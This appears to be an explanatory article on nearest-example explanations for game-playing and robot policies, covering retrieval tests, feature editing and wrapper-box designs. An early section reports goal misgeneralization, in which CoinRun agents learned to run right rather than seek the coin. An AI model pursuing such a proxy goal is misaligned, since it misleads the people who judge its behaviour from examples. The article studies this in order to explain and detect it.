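In another task, the policy first receives a video showing what to do. Two 15-second pauses reduced successes from 33 to 7 out of 50, because the paused frames pushed most of the video out of the memory. The robot's current view looks the same whether or not the video is still in memory.

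If the memory contains several frames that look almost identical to the query but lead to different actions, something outside the frame may be determining the action.

### Two possible reasons always occur together

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then placed the coin randomly, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, though they still avoided obstacles and enemies competently.

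Now take a query from an ordinary training level, with the agent running right. The nearest frame also shows the agent running right, with the coin somewhere ahead. If the coin is always to the right, "go towards the coin" and "go right" give the same action in every stored observation. The nearest frame therefore can't show which rule the agent follows, though a viewer will naturally think it is going for the coin. A different layer, a better distance measure or a hundred neighbours instead of one would make no difference.

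A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

Recordings from levels with a misplaced coin can also mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of such levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% just by running into it on the way. The agent's collection rate is therefore little evidence that it was looking for coins. The paper suggests that its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. A program that retrieves a frame from one of these levels could well show the agent about to touch a coin it is not aiming for.

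The two reasons can also be properties of the same object. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to look for the colour. Every frame from its training would have shown a yellow line, so viewers might just as easily have thought the agent was looking for the shape.

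Varied training data can make a policy learn the intended rule. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations that separate a wrong goal from the intended one "proxy-distinguishing". If they are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal still earns almost as much reward as one with the right goal. Their rarity also makes retrieval harder, because a search from an ordinary query will usually return an ordinary frame even if the memory contains a few that separate the two goals.

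Robot data has the same problem, because researchers often record each task in its own setting. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLA π0 on two robot-arm tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they gave the instruction for one task but used the other task's camera position, the robot often did the other task, and its success rate was 20%. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the robot no longer chose its task by camera position, and its success rate rose to 75%.

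Xing and colleagues measure how closely two features go together using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each part, tasks and viewpoints vary independently, and $C$ is the total entropy of the tasks and viewpoints within the parts, in bits. Then

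$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

With one task and one viewpoint in each part, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each part, each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so $C = 4$ and $\bar{I} = 0.5$. In their experiments, more variety within each part generally made policies less likely to follow the viewpoint. This variety helps someone viewing retrieved examples much less, because the memory still contains no frame that shows a task from one part with a viewpoint from the other.

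Policies trained on identical data give the clearest evidence that examples can't show whether a policy followed the instruction or the camera viewpoint. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two simulated tasks, each with a different viewpoint. The viewpoint never led SmolVLA to do the wrong task, but it often misled a variant with the same structure and a different pretrained vision-language model. An outside encoder would give both policies the same neighbours despite this difference.

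The policy's own representation is more informative, but only for queries that separate the two reasons. Gerigk and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other, and recorded the vector $h$ from the last layer of the part that produces actions. They compared it with two averages from ordinary training combinations: $c_{\text{task}}$, for frames with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$, for frames with the same viewpoint. The *action margin* is

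$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert_2 - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert_2}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert_2}$$

If $h$ is 4 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 1 unit from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the averages are 5 units apart, then $m = 0.6$. The positive value means the policy represents the situation more like the task that usually goes with that viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin closely tracked how often the robot did the wrong task (rank correlation 0.83).

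Sometimes a query happens to contain only one of the two possible reasons for an action. *PerturBot* (2026) reports that a robot may lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. In successful demonstrations, the gripper normally closes on an object and then lifts, so the policy could have learned to respond to the closed gripper or to the object. When the gripper is empty, the nearest demonstration would show an object between the fingers, and the viewer could see that the query has none. Usually, though, the query contains both a closed gripper and an object. A viewer who mistakenly thinks the policy responds to the object would then see the same retrieved frames as if that were true.

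### The stored action was random

Any recording of play can be affected by random exploratory actions, which were a possible problem in the Space Invaders study. If an agent picks uniformly at random from six actions 20% of the time, the stored action differs from the policy's first choice in $0.2 \times 5/6 = 1/6$ of the frames.

An unlike neighbour is especially likely to be one of these frames. If the policy prefers to move left everywhere around the query and the random picks are independent, the probability that at least one of the $k$ nearest frames has a different label is

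$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^k$$

The chance of finding at least one such frame is 84% among ten frames and 97% among twenty. On average, the first such frame is the sixth nearest. The search stops there, though the closest situation in which the policy really would choose another action may be thousands of frames further away.

A larger memory makes the error more convincing. With more recordings, the sixth-nearest frame looks even more like the query, so the viewer sees two almost identical images with different actions. A random number generator caused the difference in actions, but the viewer would naturally attribute it to some tiny difference between the images.

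Like neighbours are safer, because a random action that matches the policy's choice still gives the frame the right label. The exception is an action that the policy rarely prefers. If "fire without moving" is the policy's first choice in only 1% of frames, then about 0.8% of all frames have that label because the policy chose it, and 3.3% have it because of a random pick. The policy would therefore have preferred another action in about four fifths of the frames with that label. The same problem arises when a viewer asks why the agent did not take a particular rare action.

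A surprising label is not always an error, because some policies sample from their action probabilities. An action with a probability of 30% will regularly appear in the recordings, and it shows what the policy might do. Human demonstrations have no deliberate exploration, but they do include slips. In each case, the seconds after the retrieved frame may help explain the label. If the agent moves right once and immediately returns to moving left, the step to the right was probably random.

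### The unlike neighbour differs in too many ways

An unlike neighbour with a correct label shows a situation in which the policy prefers another action. The two frames usually differ in several ways, so to learn why the action changed, the viewer has to work out which differences mattered. If the frames differ in five ways, any of 31 combinations of those differences ($2^5 - 1$) could have changed the action.

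Some differences may work against the change in action. Suppose a policy moves right when a score is above zero, and the query has a score of −1, so the agent moves left. In the retrieved frame, an extra enemy adds 3 to the score, a damaged barrier subtracts 1, and a bullet in a new position has no effect. The new score is +1, so the agent moves right. A highlight would mark all three objects in the same colour, although only the enemy explains the change.

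Even in simple data, cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary rarely differ in only one or two features. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* compared such pairs in 20 widely used datasets, where each case is a row of features such as a person's age and income. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and most differed in more than five. This count treated any numerical difference, however small, as a change. A more lenient count found more pairs with only one or two differences, but they were still rare.

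These figures cover all pairs, but a search picks the closest one, so the typical unlike neighbour should be better than the typical pair. But images are harder because a game frame contains dozens of objects that move independently.

If the unlike neighbour is far from the query, most of the visible differences are probably unrelated to the decision. A very small distance does not guarantee a good explanation either, since two nearly identical frames may have different actions only because of a random choice or something that happened earlier. The most useful unlike neighbours differ from the query in a small but visible way. Even then, the viewer can only guess that this difference changed the action until someone changes only that feature and runs the policy again.

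## How can a nearest-example explanation be tested and made more faithful?

The most direct test of an example is to change the feature it points to and rerun the policy. That takes some work for each decision, so it makes sense to start with easier tests that rule out poor neighbours and distance measures.

### Checking distances and actions

A program can withhold neighbours that are too distant, much as the Action Lookup Table rejects poor matches. To set the limit, it can measure the distance from each stored observation to the nearest one in another episode, then take a high percentile of those distances. If the 99th percentile is 1.2, the program can show a neighbour at a distance of 0.5 but should withhold one at 3.0. Each action needs its own limit, because observations with a rare action are usually further apart.

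A neighbour can also be close and have a very different action. Grachev and colleagues propose *Local Action Consistency* (LAC) to measure how often this happens. They take a frame $q$ from a held-out demonstration, find its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}_k(q)$, and compare the action chunks that followed. $\mathcal{C}(q)$ is the set of all stored frames from the same task:

$$\text{LAC@}k(q) = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k(q)} \lVert a_q - a_i \rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}(q)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}(q)} \lVert a_q - a_j \rVert_2^2}$$

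Suppose the gripper moved 4 cm after the query frame, and 3 and 5 cm after its two nearest neighbours. The average squared difference between the query's movement and its neighbours' is 1. If the task has only two other stored frames, with movements of 0 and 8 cm, the average over all four stored frames is $(1 + 1 + 16 + 16)/4 = 8.5$, and LAC is $1 - 1/8.5 \approx 0.88$. A value of 0 would mean that the neighbours' actions were no more similar to the query's than an average frame's from the task.

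In a game with a fixed list of actions, LAC compares how often the query's action differs from those of its neighbours with how often it differs from those of all frames. If these rates are 10% and 60%, LAC is $1 - 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.83$. This test only works if the search doesn't filter by action, because otherwise every neighbour would match automatically.

Across image encoders, LAC correlated with how often a robot succeeded when it acted on the retrieved examples (Pearson 0.78). The rank correlation was lower, at 0.61, and Grachev and colleagues say LAC cannot reliably rank encoders of similar quality. It is better at identifying bad encoders. The image vectors of the fine-tuned π0, which made retrieval fail badly, had a LAC of 0.55, while all the others scored between 0.76 and 0.88.

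Grachev and colleagues also trained a simple transformation of the ResNet-18 vectors to increase LAC. This raised the success rate of a basic lookup from 88.7% to 93.0% on LIBERO, and from 75.5% to 81.7% on LIBERO-Plus. When camera angles changed, the lookup with transformed vectors succeeded in 88% of attempts, while no other policy they tested exceeded 73%.

But none of these improvements used the policy to be explained. LAC uses the demonstrators' actions, so a high score shows that the neighbours are relevant to the task. To test whether they are relevant to a particular policy, a program could run that policy on the query and every stored frame, then use its outputs in the formula in place of the demonstrators' actions.

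### Randomising the network

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) checks whether a distance depends on what a network has learned, using a test that other researchers designed for heatmaps. The training examples are ranked by similarity to a query, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. If the rank correlation between the two rankings is near 1, training made almost no difference to the ranking, so the distance fails the test.

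Comparing raw inputs gives a correlation of exactly 1, because it doesn't involve the network. Comparing the last hidden layer passed the test on all six datasets, with either Euclidean or cosine distance. Comparing all the hidden layers joined into one vector failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two datasets, probably because early layers preserve much of the input even when their weights are random.

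To run this test on a policy, the program should keep the original action for the query, because a random network would often choose a different action, and the filter alone would then change the examples.

An explanation should pass this test, but passing shows only that the network affects the search. The features that make examples similar may still be irrelevant to the action. For example, DreamerV3's neighbours would probably pass, even though they often shared a background with the query.

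### Same action, different situation

Hanawa and colleagues also tested whether the most similar training example had the same class as the network's prediction. With $C$ equally common classes, a randomly chosen example would pass this test $1/C$ of the time, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes.

They then made the task harder by randomly merging each dataset's classes into two new ones and training a network to tell those apart. For example, cats and lorries might both belong to class A. The nearest example to a picture of a cat should still be a cat, even though a lorry would have the same label.

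This second test is especially relevant to policies, because a policy often takes the same action in different kinds of situation. A Space Invaders agent may move left to dodge a bullet or to line up a shot. If someone asks why it dodged, a frame in which it was lining up a shot shows the same action but explains it poorly.

| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
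|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Last hidden layer, dot product | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| RelatIF | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradients, cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

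These averages cover images, text and tables, and most varied widely between datasets, so small differences mean little. Still, the last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs on the merged classes. Training a network to separate A from B does little to make its last layer distinguish cats from lorries when both are in the same merged class. Training a policy may likewise do little to make its last layer distinguish between different grounds for moving left. Searching all the layers recovers some of that detail, but the results depend less on what the network learned.

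Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing gradients by cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Their analysis of a simple linear classifier shows why it is so good at matching classes. For two examples with inputs $x$ and $x'$, the score is

$$\cos(r, r') \, \cos(x, x')$$

where $r$ lists the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the example's own label. Suppose a policy has two actions and gives the query a 90% probability of LEFT. Then $r = (-0.1, 0.1)$. A stored LEFT frame with a probability of 80% has $r' = (-0.2, 0.2)$, which points the same way, so the first cosine is 1. For a stored RIGHT frame it is −1.

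With two actions, the first factor therefore does exactly what a filter by action does. A program that already filters has that benefit, so the 99.6% is not a reason to switch to gradients. The 75.3% on merged classes is a better reason, because the first factor alone scored only about as well as chance there. A filter would probably narrow that gap too, since it removes neighbours from the wrong merged class, which can't belong to the right original class.

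The dot product did badly because it rewards long vectors. Suppose the query has length 1. An entry of length 1 pointing in the same direction scores 1, but an almost unrelated entry of length 20, with a cosine of 0.1, scores 2. Hanawa and colleagues similarly explain that influence functions keep returning outliers because those examples have extremely long gradients. This counts against using influence functions to measure similarity, but not against using them to measure influence.

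### Editing the feature

The tests so far assess a distance measure. Editing assesses what a viewer concludes from a particular example. If the viewer thinks the agent would move right because of an extra enemy in the unlike neighbour, someone can add that enemy to the query, leave everything else alone and run the policy. The effect on the probability of the other action $a'$ is

$$\Delta = \pi(A(s_{\text{edited}}), a') - \pi(A(s), a')$$

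In the earlier example, an agent moves right if a score is above zero. The query scored −1, and the retrieved frame had an extra enemy (+3), a damaged barrier (−1) and a bullet in a new position (0). Adding only the enemy to the query gives a score of 2, so the agent moves right. Adding only the damaged barrier gives −2, and moving only the bullet leaves the score at −1. Three quick runs of the policy therefore show that the enemy is the difference that changes the action, which a reader could not tell from the highlighted frames.

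We can test a like neighbour by removing a feature that the two frames share. If the action doesn't change, the feature wasn't necessary, but it may still have contributed. For instance, when two bullets are falling towards the ship, the agent may still dodge after either one is removed, because the other remains.

An edited frame is no longer a real observation, so it can have the same problems as a generated one. Placing the object with the game's simulator is safer than pasting it into the image, and an agent that receives four frames needs the edit in all four. It also helps to paste in an irrelevant object of the same size for comparison. If that changes the action just as much, the policy may just be reacting to an unusual image. The experiments that moved CoinRun's coin and altered a robot's time stamps were tests of this kind, and both revealed reasons that were not apparent from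 the recorded frames.

A program can also use the neighbour to edit the query. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* describes Native Guide, a method for classifiers of time series such as heartbeats. It retrieves the nearest unlike neighbour, finds the part of the signal that most affects the classification, and uses both to adapt the query until its class changes. A related method for tabular data finds pairs of real cases with different outcomes that differ in at most two features, then makes the same changes to the query. The paper cites user testing in which people preferred counterfactuals with two or three differences. Most retrieved game frames would have far more.

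### Weighting features by their contribution

If a distance includes features that the policy ignores, the obvious fix is to give them less weight. This idea is older than deep learning. A review summarised in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) found 21 earlier systems that paired a neural network with a case-based system, typically using weights from the network to guide retrieval. Some used global weights, which are the same for every query, and others used local weights, which vary between queries. Local weights suit policies better, because a bullet matters when it is above the ship and hardly at all when on the other side of the screen.

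One local method from the mid-2000s makes many slightly altered copies of the query and records the network's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs and uses the model's coefficients as weights in the nearest-neighbour search.

Kenny and Keane's twin systems take the weights directly from the network. They multiply each number in the latent representation by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. If $w_{a,j}$ connects the $j$th number to action $a$, its contribution is $c_j = w_{a,j} z_j$, and the search compares contributions:

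$$d(s, s_i) = \lVert c(s) - c(s_i) \rVert_2$$

This fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the policy used only $z_1 - z_2$ and ignored $z_3$. Only the difference between the action scores affects the probabilities, so it is best to use LEFT's connections minus RIGHT's, which are $(5, -5, 0)$.

| | Latent representation | Contributions | Old distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
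| Query | (1.0, 0.5, 0) | (5.0, −2.5, 0) | | |
| A | (1.0, 0.4, 2.0) | (5.0, −2.0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | (3.5, −3.0, 0) | 0.32 | 1.58 |

The search now picks A, which has almost the same probability of LEFT as the query. The difference in $z_3$ disappears because $z_3$ has no connection to the decision.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* reports that this weighting consistently finds good examples and beats the older schemes. Kenny and Keane were testing their own method, and they tested it on classification and regression, not on policies. The calculation is exact only when a single linear layer follows the latent representation. For other layers, the program has to estimate each feature's contribution, for example with a heatmap. Poché and colleagues point out that researchers have questioned whether such estimates capture a network's internal process, so distances based on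 them are open to the same doubt. Even exact contributions don't show what each of the 256 numbers responds to in the image.

### Showing several examples

Another repair is to show several neighbours instead of one, ideally from different episodes, which is also how retrieval works best. When Grachev and colleagues tuned their robot's search, the number of neighbours had by far the largest effect on success, followed by the rule that each must come from a different demonstration.

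If a decision depends on many neighbours, though, showing them all is fully faithful but can overwhelm people, while showing only a few is simpler but less faithful (Su, Li and Lease, 2023, *Wrapper Boxes*). Basing the decision on fewer examples solves both problems, though it may reduce accuracy. When the few nearest examples disagree with the prediction, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest ones whose majority agrees with it. That avoids a confusing display, but it also hides a sign that the decision was close. Showing them all and stating the count would be more informative.

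Like and unlike neighbours can also appear together. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) offers a version of this for classifiers. It chooses examples by influence, requires them to be near the query, and varies them to avoid repetition. The selection depends on what the viewer needs. For a prediction that seems correct, AIDE shows supporting examples from both classes. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows both supporting and opposing examples, and for a wrong one, every combination of class and influence.

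People viewing a policy could use something similar. Three frames in which the agent moved left, next to three similar frames in which it moved right, would show what the first three share and where the behaviour changes. Nobody seems to have tested this with a game-playing agent. It may not stop people from trusting bad decisions, since participants in the insulin study saw one example of each kind and still followed wrong advice.

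### Wrapper boxes and prototypes

With any of these repairs, one program still chooses the action and another searches for examples. The alternative is to make the examples part of the policy.

Su and colleagues build text classifiers whose predictions come from a simpler model, which they call a *wrapper box*. They train a neural network as usual, discard its final layer, and give its latent representations to the wrapper box, which can be a vote among the nearest training examples. In that case, the examples that vote determine the prediction by construction.

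Replacing the final layer with nearest neighbours changed accuracy by less than 1% across three language models and two tasks. However, the kinds of errors can change even when overall accuracy barely does. With one of the models, the wrapper's recall for toxic messages fell by 5.6%, so it missed more of them, while its precision rose by 5%.

Su and colleagues stress that the explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network. Anyone who wants these explanations therefore has to use the wrapper's predictions too. The network that produces the latent representations remains as opaque as before.

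Su and colleagues also searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper, they found such a set for every test message. The median set size for toxic messages was 211, out of roughly 6,900 training examples. So even when a model decides by its neighbours, removing a single neighbour is usually far from enough to change the prediction. The network's representations stayed fixed in this test, so removing an example removed its vote but not its earlier effect on training.

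A wrapper can also use *prototypes*, which are a few cases that represent the whole training set. Su and colleagues' simplest version groups the training data into two or three clusters and gives each new message the label of the nearest cluster centre, with only slightly lower accuracy. But a cluster centre is an average of latent representations, so a viewer can only be shown some of the cluster's members. Changing a prediction required removing a median of 6,377 examples, almost the whole training set for toxic messages. A policy could use the same design with prototypes such as "bullet directly above the ship", each adding votes for certain actions. Its reasoning would be short enough to read, but the viewer would still depend on the network's measure of how well the current frame matches each prototype.

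Grachev and colleagues' lookups with the image vectors of large robot policies were in effect wrapper boxes, and π0's collapse shows that this approach can reduce performance much more for policies than for classifiers. A classifier's mistake affects one answer, but a robot's mistake can take it somewhere its demonstrations don't cover, where the next neighbour is likely to be a worse match.

### Estimating an action's value from stored examples

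In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) designed a policy that uses past examples to estimate how well each possible action would turn out. They intended it for decisions such as cancer treatment, where a doctor might want to see examples of earlier patients who received the same therapy.

Their controller first learns a network $b$ that turns an observation, a possible action and the recent history into a vector. A linear function turns that vector into an estimate of future reward. To make a decision, the controller samples 100 possible actions and tries to write the vector for each one as a weighted average of stored examples:

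$$b(o, a, h) \approx \sum_c w_c \, b_c, \qquad \hat{v}(a) = \sum_c w_c \, v_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

Here $v_c$ is the reward that followed example $c$. The weights cannot be negative. The controller picks a small set of examples that closely surround the new vector, then chooses the action with the highest estimate $\hat{v}$.

Suppose the vector for moving left is 60% of one example with a later reward of 10 and 40% of another with a later reward of 5. The estimate for moving left is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the estimate for moving right is 7, the controller moves left, and the viewer can check the sum.

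Some vectors do not match any mixture of the stored examples. The distance from such a vector to the nearest mixture, called the *residual*, measures how far the controller would have to extrapolate. The possible error in the estimate grows in proportion to the residual, so the controller considers only the sampled actions with the smallest residuals.

This limit was essential on a simulated task of balancing pendulums with different dynamics, where scores closer to zero are better. The controller scored −1.25 when it considered the best half of the sampled actions, −503 with 90%, and −853 with all of them. But the limit is relative, so half of the actions would qualify even in a completely unfamiliar situation. A display therefore also needs an absolute limit like the one described at the start of this section.

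With 100,000 recorded steps, the controller scored −1.39, about the same as the best opaque method (−1.5). A controller that used only the nearest neighbour scored −557. On records from more than 6,000 hospital patients, a version that imitates doctors' decisions about oxygen therapy was about as accurate as a neural network trained by behaviour cloning.

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues also changed the stored examples to test whether the controller's behaviour would change. In a maze, the controller had to combine routes from different experts because none of them had gone all the way from its start to its goal. When they repeated one expert's recordings up to four times, the controller took that expert's route more often. When they removed most of those recordings, it usually took the other route and still reached the goal in most runs. This is better evidence that examples affect a policy than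 any resemblance between frames.

The network $b$ remains opaque. The viewer can see that two past patients account for 60% and 40% of an estimate, but not why the network placed the new patient between them.

### When the neighbours matter but their actions hardly do

Retrieval can improve a policy without making it much easier to explain. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, built a policy, DARP, that retrieves the $k$ nearest demonstration states each time it acts. A neural network $f_\theta$ receives each neighbour $s_i$, the action $a_i$ recorded there, and the difference between the neighbour and the query. It proposes an action, and the policy averages the proposals:

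$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k(s)} f_\theta(s_i, a_i, s_i - s)$$

The averaging discourages abrupt changes between similar states, which helps when small errors have carried the robot away from its demonstrations.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DARP |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer (simulated) | 54% | 85% |
| Threading a needle, from images (simulated) | 38% | 76% |
| Attaching a table leg (real robot) | 44% | 92% |

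Simply copying the nearest neighbour's action did much worse. On a simulated hopping robot, it scored 712, compared with 2,314 for behaviour cloning and 3,546 for DARP.

Every action DARP takes depends on identifiable demonstrations, but identifying them does not fully explain the action. Pfeifer and colleagues tested parts of the design one at a time on a block-stacking task. Leaving out the neighbours' recorded actions had only a modest effect, but leaving out the neighbours' differences from the query, or choosing neighbours at random, reduced performance far more. The policy mainly uses the neighbours as reference points, and the network has learned what to do at a given offset from each one.

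A viewer who sees the nearest demonstration with its action will therefore probably be misled. If the demonstrators moved 2, 3 and 4 cm at the three nearest states, the network might propose 5, 5 and 5.6 cm, and the robot would move 5.2 cm, further than any of them. A faithful display would show the proposals next to the recorded actions, but the step from recorded action to proposal happens inside an ordinary neural network.

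A distance limit might also withhold examples when retrieval makes the difference between success and failure. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six attempts in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the two methods diverged, the robot was in a state less likely than 99% of the training states, although the differences from its neighbours were still of a familiar kind.

### When people and networks see different similarities

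Every method in this section uses a network to measure similarity, and the viewer may judge similarity differently. The tests can confirm that a distance depends on the policy and that neighbours have similar actions, but not that a person comparing two frames will notice the feature that made them neighbours, as in the earlier case of the red, round objects.

People also disagree about which examples are convincing. Hanawa and colleagues discuss a classifier that labels a cat "animal" and supports this with a picture of a frog. Some viewers will accept the frog because both animals have eyes, and others will find it absurd. Hanawa and colleagues prefer an example of another cat because it should satisfy everyone. They also argue that people would start to ignore a model whose examples look illogical, even if its predictions were right, but they did not test this with people.

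One response is to choose a distance that matches human judgement, for instance by using an encoder trained to recognise everyday objects. The examples would look more sensible, but the method would fail the randomisation test and lose informative matches such as the rotated robot arm. A distance can match human judgement and also reflect the policy only where the policy happens to represent the scene as people do.

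A better response is to keep the policy's own distance and test which features affect it by editing the retrieved frame instead of the query. Suppose the neighbour is at a distance of 0.3 and both frames show a red ball. A tester can change the stored frame's ball to blue, encode the frame again and measure the new distance, then repeat this with a red cube in place of the original ball. If the blue ball is at 0.4 and the red cube at 2.1, the match depended mostly on shape. The caption can include this, so the viewer has to guess less about what the two frames have in common. The same test works for wrapper boxes and other policies that act on their neighbours, where it also shows which features give an example its weight in the decision.

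Researchers can also test an explanation by showing people a query with its neighbours and asking what the policy will do after a specific change to the scene. If people confidently predict the wrong action, the examples are misleading them, however well the distance measure did on the automatic tests.
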